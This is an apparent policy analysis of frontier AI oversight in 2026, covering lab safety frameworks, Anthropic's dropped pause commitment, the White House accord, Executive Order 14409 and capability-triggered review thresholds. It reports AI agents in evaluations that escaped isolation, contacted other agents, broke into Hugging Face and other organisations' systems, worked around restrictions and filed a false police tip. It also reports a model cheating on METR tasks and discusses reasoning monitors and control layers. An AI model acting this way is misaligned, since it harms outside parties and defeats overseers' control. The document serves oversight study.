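Other employees can object but cannot veto. At least 200 of them must see the full report. Anyone on staff can report a violation anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

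OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used similar steps. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company must produce a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before it releases a model that has reached a critical level of ability, and internal governance bodies review the case. That version also extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. None of the three frameworks lets an outsider stop a release.

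Anthropic has revised its framework most often. It published four versions between September 2023 and May 2025 and five more between February and July 2026. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had replaced its original framework once and Google DeepMind had revised its own twice.

### The argument

The argument that company safety structures lag behind has four premises. Companies built their checks around public release, but a model can now do harm during training, testing and internal use. New models arrive weeks apart, too fast for careful review. The decision-makers profit from speed. They can also rewrite any commitment that becomes inconvenient. If all four are true, company oversight will fall behind whenever keeping up would cost the company money.

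### Checks built around public release

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest test of the first premise, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
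|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents | The leaders who later handle the July outage are unaware of the messaging |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service | Staff take the service offline and fix the flaw they find; hacking tests resume on July 7 |
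| July 8–13 | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI has not yet connected it with its own tests |
| July 19–21 | A security alert at OpenAI prompts a wider investigation | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, informs Hugging Face on July 20 and goes public on July 21 |

OpenAI had three chances to prevent the break-in, but each time its staff noticed only part of the problem or misjudged how serious it was. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign of the problem and the investigation that uncovered all of it. OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of understanding what had happened. Hugging Face, which knew much less about the cause, had gone public three days before OpenAI's alert.

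OpenAI already had AI monitors reading the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In another test after the incident, adding the software and instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

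OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, since the filters would have hidden what the models could do. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can be done without making a model less capable. The incident supports the first premise because OpenAI protected its customers better than it protected outsiders from its own experiments.

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI handled the warnings comes from OpenAI itself, although the security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published, sought instead to explain why the models acted as they did. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and so left out both the sighting in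 May and the detection on July 19. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.

By the end of August, OpenAI had started requiring monitors to read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. The company had also written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Had a rule like that applied on June 27, staff would have needed a reason to let the run continue rather than a reason to stop it.

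OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. These changes are substantial, but they came after an outside company was harmed.

Anthropic's incidents show a similar weakness in testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) traces them to a failure of isolation. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company began disclosing the cases on July 30, but outsiders did not have the full count until September 9.

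A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most, a model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times (2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, ten weeks after disclosing the first of the four break-ins.

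The Hugging Face case and these reports probably don't cover every incident. In late July, The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR asked the companies to log such incidents systematically and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones.

The first premise therefore describes well how companies worked until the summer of 2026, but it is becoming less accurate. Anthropic's policy already covers some unreleased models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on review before internal deployment and on isolating models during training and evaluation. Such plans still depend on competent execution, since a single configuration mistake defeated the isolation of Anthropic's tests.

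### Reviews and the pace of releases

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. In six months, several models can appear and measured abilities can more than double.

The policy partly makes up for this. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. Because the comparison is with analysed models, not just the previous release, a series of small improvements should eventually trigger another analysis. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The deadline therefore depends on Anthropic's own judgment, and staff may already be using the model when Anthropic makes that determination.

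More frequent reviews can be less thorough. The first version of the policy called for testing every three months. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company missed one deadline by three days, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That was a reasonable trade when models changed more slowly, but six months is a long time to wait at current growth rates.

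Anthropic's threshold for automated research suggests that a careful review can come late. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's contribution, so that further acceleration seems likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold.

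On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In the same filing, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred. On November 9, it concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

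If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic recognised the crossing almost four months late. The delay may have done little harm, since METR also judged that the risk at the time was low. METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. Basing the decision on expected progress is a sensible response to this uncertainty, because a company that waits for proof will always be late. It also leaves more to the company's judgment, which makes the next premise more important.

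### Decision-makers who gain from speed

The chief executives who decide on releases also have to persuade investors that their companies will stay ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

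Basu also cites the most direct evidence for this premise, a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Commercial pressure is a less obvious explanation for the June 27 advice to let the evaluation continue, because that advice came from on-call staff handling an alert, not from executives planning a launch. Better incentives for executives would not necessarily have changed the staff's advice, though a clear rule might have.

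Companies sometimes accept expensive delays. OpenAI says its summer pause came at significant cost, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

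These decisions show that companies don't always put profit first, but they are weaker evidence that companies will hold back before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's pause followed a public embarrassment, and Anthropic's followed months of incidents across the industry. Pausing general release also doesn't by itself reduce the risks of using a model inside the company.

### The pause commitment Anthropic dropped

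The fourth premise, that companies can rewrite their commitments, is plainly true. It matters most when a company removes a promise that was meant to hold under pressure.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

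The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

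This is a serious argument, since a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false reassurance. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so the company gave up the commitment before anyone could see whether keeping it would have made the world less safe. The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and crossing it would have brought extra requirements under the old policy. That difficulty could equally have been an honest reason to think the old thresholds no longer worked.

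Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is when a company faces the most pressure to cut corners.

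The policy lets Anthropic pause in other circumstances, and November's pause on releases shows that it sometimes will, but the public can no longer predict when. Under the old policy, an outsider could say in advance that Anthropic ought to stop, and could accuse it of breaking its word if it didn't.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the rewrite a broken commitment. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

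Not every revision has weakened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Other revisions are harder to classify. In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats one of its security standards had to withstand, because it judged that they did not significantly affect the risk at that level of model capability.

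On July 8, 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. It specified that steady or slowing overall AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The change is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady trend may simply continue. But Anthropic made the change a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold.

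The board has to approve each revision after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the text with a list of changes. Outsiders can therefore see when the company loosens a rule, but they can't prevent it.

### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's dropped pause commitment. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

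Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which addresses the same charge but is not a direct reply. He describes the strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company pulls its competitors towards better practices. One mechanism is recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always take more interest once a few candidates have done so.

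He acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He says that the company has made many mistakes and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

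Amodei's claim about influence has some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's first one, and GovAI says that company frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But this influence can also lower standards. If competitors copied Anthropic's promises, they may also copy its decision to drop one, and thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic won't. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

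The statement's strongest point is about consistency. A company that calls self-improving AI dangerous, and then determines that it has met its own threshold for AI-driven research, should tell the public clearly what would make it stop. Amodei's promise to stop if safety proves impossible doesn't do this, because it leaves Anthropic to decide what would count as proof.

### The White House accord

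The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, asks every frontier developer for some of the structure that failed over the summer. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from entering systems it was not meant to enter.
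2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer addresses one weakness of the older frameworks because it applies during training as well as after release. The second would probably have helped most at OpenAI. A team responsible for checking that monitoring was running could have noticed in June that the monitoring did not cover the hacking evaluations. The New York Times says OpenAI executives ignored warnings from staff, and the fourth layer could have given staff a way to bypass those executives.

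The accord would have had less effect on the decision on June 27. An auditor or a board committee that meets every few weeks can't intervene in a run that becomes dangerous within days. Someone on duty needs the authority to stop it and instructions to do so when in doubt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this more directly than any of the four layers.

The accord leaves the details to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The companies that the auditors will examine are therefore also helping to decide what counts as good controls. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It says that the measures might eventually become laws or regulations, but sets out no path to that. President Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves.

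The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reports, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both can be right, because six competitors have publicly accepted the same basic structure, which makes it easier to criticise one that fails to build it, but the accord sets no legal penalty for failing.

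### Whether companies adapt faster than governments

Companies see their own models first, an advantage that even better-run governments could not easily match. Only OpenAI was in a position to stop the evaluation in June, because nobody outside the company knew about it. A government inspector would have needed to be in the building or have a live feed of the alerts.

Companies can also change their rules without new legislation. OpenAI announced its new monitoring requirements 38 days after the alert of July 19. Anthropic revised its policy five times in less than five months. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic also finished one of its main safety projects almost three months before the target date. The project was an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, and the goal was to match everything that participants in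 its bug bounty programme could find. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance.

Governments sometimes act as quickly as companies. The June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came much faster than OpenAI's response to its first warnings. Quick government action can also be as informal as company policy. In August, the White House discussed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported.

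A company's speed is most useful for technical safeguards, such as extending a monitor to a new kind of test or writing instructions for the staff on duty. Competitors have little reason to object to these, and the company usually benefits from avoiding another embarrassing incident. Speed is less reassuring when the safeguard means giving up a lead, because a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. Anthropic replaced its central promise in a single revision, whereas a legislature would have had to debate such a change in public.

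Even a company that always made good safety decisions could bind only itself. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy and says that third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice. The third parties would decide which companies have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

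## Review triggered by a model's capabilities

Anyone who judges whether a company's safety argument is good enough also needs a rule for when the company must make one. Under capability-triggered review, the company must do so when its model reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to take over a simulated company network without help, regardless of the date or how much computing power went into the model. This should avoid pointless reviews of weak models and catch strong ones early, but only if someone runs the right test in time.

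### What can start a review

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Very large models, before training ends | Gains from better methods, better tools or longer running times |
| A calendar date | Gradual changes, including in older models | Abilities that appear and cause harm between dates |
| Public release | Risks from ordinary customers' use | Internal models and accidents during testing |
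| An incident | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | Everything before the first harm |
| A measured ability | Dangerous models of any size, released or not | Abilities that have no test, and models that nobody tests |

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. But training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon more than tripled when testers let it use more tokens, with no change in its training compute.

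A looser kind of capability trigger needs no fixed threshold. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, favours a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier in which companies would submit any model with "materially new capabilities" to the US government's testing centre a few weeks before release. This could catch an ability that nobody has written a test for, but it leaves the developer to decide which capabilities count as materially new.

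The triggers work better in combination. A compute threshold can determine which developers have to test, and a capability test can determine which of their models need safeguards. A review on a fixed date then identifies models whose abilities have changed since the last test, and an incident can reveal that a test is missing.

### From a dangerous level to a safeguard

A capability trigger has four parts:

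1. The dangerous level describes what a model would have to be able to do for serious harm to become likely without new safeguards.
2. A test stands in for that description, since nobody can measure "could cause serious harm" directly.
3. A lower warning level tells the developer that the dangerous level is near.
4. A safeguard, chosen in advance, takes effect before the model reaches the dangerous level.

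For hacking, the dangerous level might be the ability to break into a typical company and take control of its network. The test could be a simulated network like AISI's, and the warning level could be one success in ten attempts. The safeguard might combine filters on hacking requests, access limited to vetted users, and closer monitoring inside the AI company.

The test is the hardest part to get right, because it can be easier or harder than a real attack. A trigger based on AISI's undefended ranges, for example, would go off early. Going off early is much better than going off late, provided the warning leads to closer testing and preparation and does not itself stop a release. If a warning could stop a release by itself, companies would have a strong reason to dispute every result.

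### Where to put the warning level

The warning level has to be low enough that a model can't go from just below it to the dangerous level before the next test result. Suppose testers start a round of tests every three months and each round takes a month. In the worst case, the developer's best model falls just short of the warning level on the day a round starts. The next round starts three months later and its result arrives a month after that, so ability can grow unnoticed for four months. If ability doubles every 4.2 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(4/4.2), or 1.94, in that time. The warning level therefore has to be no higher than about half the dangerous level.

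The general formula is:

W = D × 2^(−(i + t + s)/d)

W is the warning level and D is the dangerous level. Testers start a round every i months and take t months to finish it. The developer needs s months to put a safeguard in place, and ability doubles every d months. The example above assumes the safeguard is ready to switch on, so s is zero.

The table uses a dangerous level of 40-hour tasks. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that danger begins there.

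| Assumptions | Warning level |
|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, taking 1 month; doubling every 4.2 months | 21 hours |
| The same, plus 2 months to prepare the safeguard | 15 hours |
| The original case, but doubling every 3 months | 16 hours |
| The original case, but doubling every 8 months | 28 hours |
| The original case, but with monthly tests that take two weeks | 31 hours |

A month of preparation delays a review as much as a month of testing. Quick tests also benefit developers, because they allow a warning level of 31 hours, which avoids flagging many models that a 21-hour level would flag.

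Abilities jump when new models arrive, whereas the formula assumes smooth growth. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was almost two and a half times that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about three months earlier. A jump of that size would take a developer's models from a time horizon of 20 hours, just under the warning level, to 49 hours, well past the dangerous level. Testing each new model during its training, whatever the date, protects against this better than any adjustment to the formula.

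The 21-hour level is also a problem because METR considers estimates above 16 hours from its older task set unreliable. The 95% interval for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview included both the warning level and the dangerous level. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was either well below the warning level or far above the dangerous one, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

An overseer could lower the warning level to a point the tests can still measure. At the 4.2-month doubling time, ability takes about five and a half months to grow from 16 hours to 40. That covers the four months of testing delay and leaves almost seven weeks for the safeguard. METR's newer set of longer tasks might eventually support a higher warning level, but most of its human completion times are estimates, so a 21-hour threshold would still be imprecise.

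The overseer could also stop giving developers the benefit of the doubt and treat a model as past the warning level unless the top of its interval is below that level. With the threshold at 21 hours, this rule would have cleared GPT-5.2, whose interval ended at 13.6 hours. It would have flagged Opus 4.6, whose interval ended at 60.6 hours, in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The rule would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests, since a narrower interval could clear their model.

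### Executive Order 14409

The main government attempt to tie review to a model's capabilities is Executive Order 14409, which grew out of alarm over Mythos Preview. In late April 2026, the White House's cyber office met with technology companies and trade groups about the model. Officials were also considering having the Pentagon test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department then signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. President Trump refused to sign an early draft of the order that set a 90-day review period, and the version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*,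 a post on the forum LessWrong.

The text in the Federal Register gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process assesses models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

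Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Under the order, this period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, though press reports tend to describe the 30 days as coming before release.

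The order therefore has a dangerous capability level and a test for it, but its text sets no lower warning level and requires no safeguards for covered models. Designation lets officials look at the model and gives selected defenders a head start. It doesn't oblige the developer to block hacking requests or improve its security, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

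The order is also only partly triggered by capability. It covers models based on their abilities, but when officials get access depends on the developer's release plans. Thirty days is short enough that the review itself should not go out of date. The greater weakness is that the order gives officials no new power to act on a bad result.

Even so, the benchmark could outlast the voluntary scheme. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that any mandatory regime would need a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and considers this a sturdier foundation than Biden's order. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as by helping to make biological weapons, could stay below the threshold.

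### A threshold that the public cannot see

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, staff went through it with invited companies. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and uninvited companies didn't know what it contained. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants, and says the leaked details don't seem to address many of the core AI safety concerns.

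The framework was still secret on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns that include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers temporarily lost access to new American models in September.

The government's testing centre stopped publishing reports on its model reviews because officials told it to pause them while agencies put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

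A secret threshold makes the mechanism less effective, because a developer that doesn't know the dangerous level can't set a warning level below it or tell how long it has to prepare. The LessWrong post notes that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so the engineers who would build the safeguards might not be allowed to learn what triggered the review.

Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the document published. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final determination rests with the head of an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability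 Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* counts the classified benchmark among the order's main accountability gaps.

The White House declined to comment to Axios, but there are clear reasons to keep some of this secret. Public tests become outdated, as GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on recent vulnerabilities showed. A good hacking test may also contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A published threshold would show foreign governments what American officials consider dangerous, and a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

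These are good reasons to hide the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the procedure. An examining board keeps its questions secret but publishes its rules. The White House could likewise publish how long each stage takes, who can become a trusted partner and how a developer can contest a decision. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified, and its text doesn't prevent officials from publishing the framework.

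### How voluntary the process is

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose identities it shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the preview began.

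The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because no company will refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI launched its preview. Both the Center for American Progress and the James Madison Institute fear that a president could use control over releases for political ends, for example by approving one company's model and holding back a rival's.

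Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory preclearance through this order, because it relied on no existing statute and had no new law from Congress. Export controls did rest on an existing power, so they gave officials leverage that the order did not.

But the events of June are weak evidence of how well capability triggers work. The benchmark was not due until August, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had no agreed threshold to cross. Officials were reacting to particular models, and no published rule would have let a company predict which model they would react to next.

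Google's autumn releases are better evidence of how the process has worked since the framework was finished. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to approved security partners on September 30 and opened it more widely on October 13. On October 28 it announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, again for selected defenders first. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails before a broad release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that release on November 10, giving access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

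Google said Carbon was going through the government's voluntary testing process, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the announcement by the software directory TrustList. The public doesn't know whether the NSA director designated Carbon, how long officials had the model before October 28, or whether their findings changed anything.

Carbon and Argon each spent 13 days in restricted release, although Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability and Argon scored 50. If the length of the restriction depended on capability, Carbon would probably have been restricted for longer. The equal periods look more like a fixed schedule than a response to test results, though two releases are too few to be sure.

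### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before the order, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview with no government threshold to guide it. As a safeguard, it shared the model with only 50 organisations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

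The choice of partners soon became political. Anthropic wanted to add 70 more organisations, but the White House opposed this on national security grounds. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. CISA had to wait about two months for full access. Even then, it had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A scheme that puts defenders first should have included CISA from the beginning. Officials could use the order's provision for choosing partners jointly to prevent a repeat.

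The restriction gave defenders about nine weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Defenders used the time mostly to find flaws, and by late May maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Google's 13 days are less than a third of the median time it takes to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

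A head start that ends on a set date therefore rewards finding flaws more than fixing them. A developer could instead keep a model restricted until maintainers had fixed an agreed share of the most serious flaws it had found. This would tie the end of the restriction to the risk. But it would also make the launch depend on how quickly open-source volunteers fixed the flaws, so developers would have a good reason to pay for that work.

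Restricting access also takes continuing effort. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which Google used for Argon and Carbon, requires background checks on organisations and phishing-resistant logins. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it and may not share or resell it. They may simulate attacks or reverse-engineer malware only for defence or academic research. These terms make misuse easier to trace, but they are much easier to apply to a few hundred organisations than to a few hundred thousand.

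### When a model improves after its review

A single review is enough only if the model does not change afterward, and Mythos Preview later became better at hacking. A capability trigger would have caught that gain, but only if someone had tested the model again. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to maintain the benchmark but does not require anyone to retest a model after release.

The developer of a closed model can run the tests after every significant update and tighten access if the result is bad. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further on their own computers. A review before release therefore has to account for capabilities that other people could add, for instance by having testers remove the model's restrictions and train it on hacking problems.

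A better harness or a larger token budget can raise a model's performance without any change to the model. If such an improvement more than tripled the length of the tasks a model could handle, as extra tokens did for GPT-5.3 Codex, the warning level on the illustrative 40-hour scale would have to fall from 21 hours to about six.

Leading models reached six hours last winter, so a warning level that low would now always be triggered and would no longer distinguish between frontier models. Overseers would do better to build the allowance into the test by giving the model the best tools and largest budget that a likely attacker would have. The test would then measure the whole system, and overseers would have a reason to repeat it when a major new tool appears. Because the order designates models, overseers could easily overlook improvements in everything around them.

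### Developers who decline and models that stay internal

A voluntary trigger covers only the developers who submit their models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House pressed Meta to join OpenAI, Google and other companies that already did so. Meta later appeared on AI Now's list of participants in the framework. Such pressure can work on a large American company that wants good relations with the government, but it has much less influence on Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models.

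The NSA can test Kimi without Moonshot's consent because anyone can download the model. But by the time the NSA can download it, attackers can too, and no safeguard on the model will hold. If a model crosses the threshold, that can still trigger measures that don't depend on the developer, such as warning hospitals and utilities or speeding up patches. When a developer declines testing, these defensive measures may be all that a capability trigger can produce.

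Capability triggers should be most useful for internal models, because a model's abilities don't depend on its release. The order partly allows for this by letting developers ask about models "under development". But the access period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so there is no date to count from when a company plans no such release, as with the research model behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

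Overseers also can't ask for tests of a model they have never heard of. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure would show overseers which internal systems do important work, but it would not by itself show how capable those systems are. Amodei has proposed a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and that wait would depend on similar information.

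A hacking test can itself do damage, so even a developer that tests its internal models promptly has to choose safeguards before it knows the result. It can base them on the previous model's result. If that model exceeded the warning level, staff should treat its successor as dangerous from the start of training, with working isolation and monitoring, until tests show otherwise.

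## External audits and evaluators inside companies

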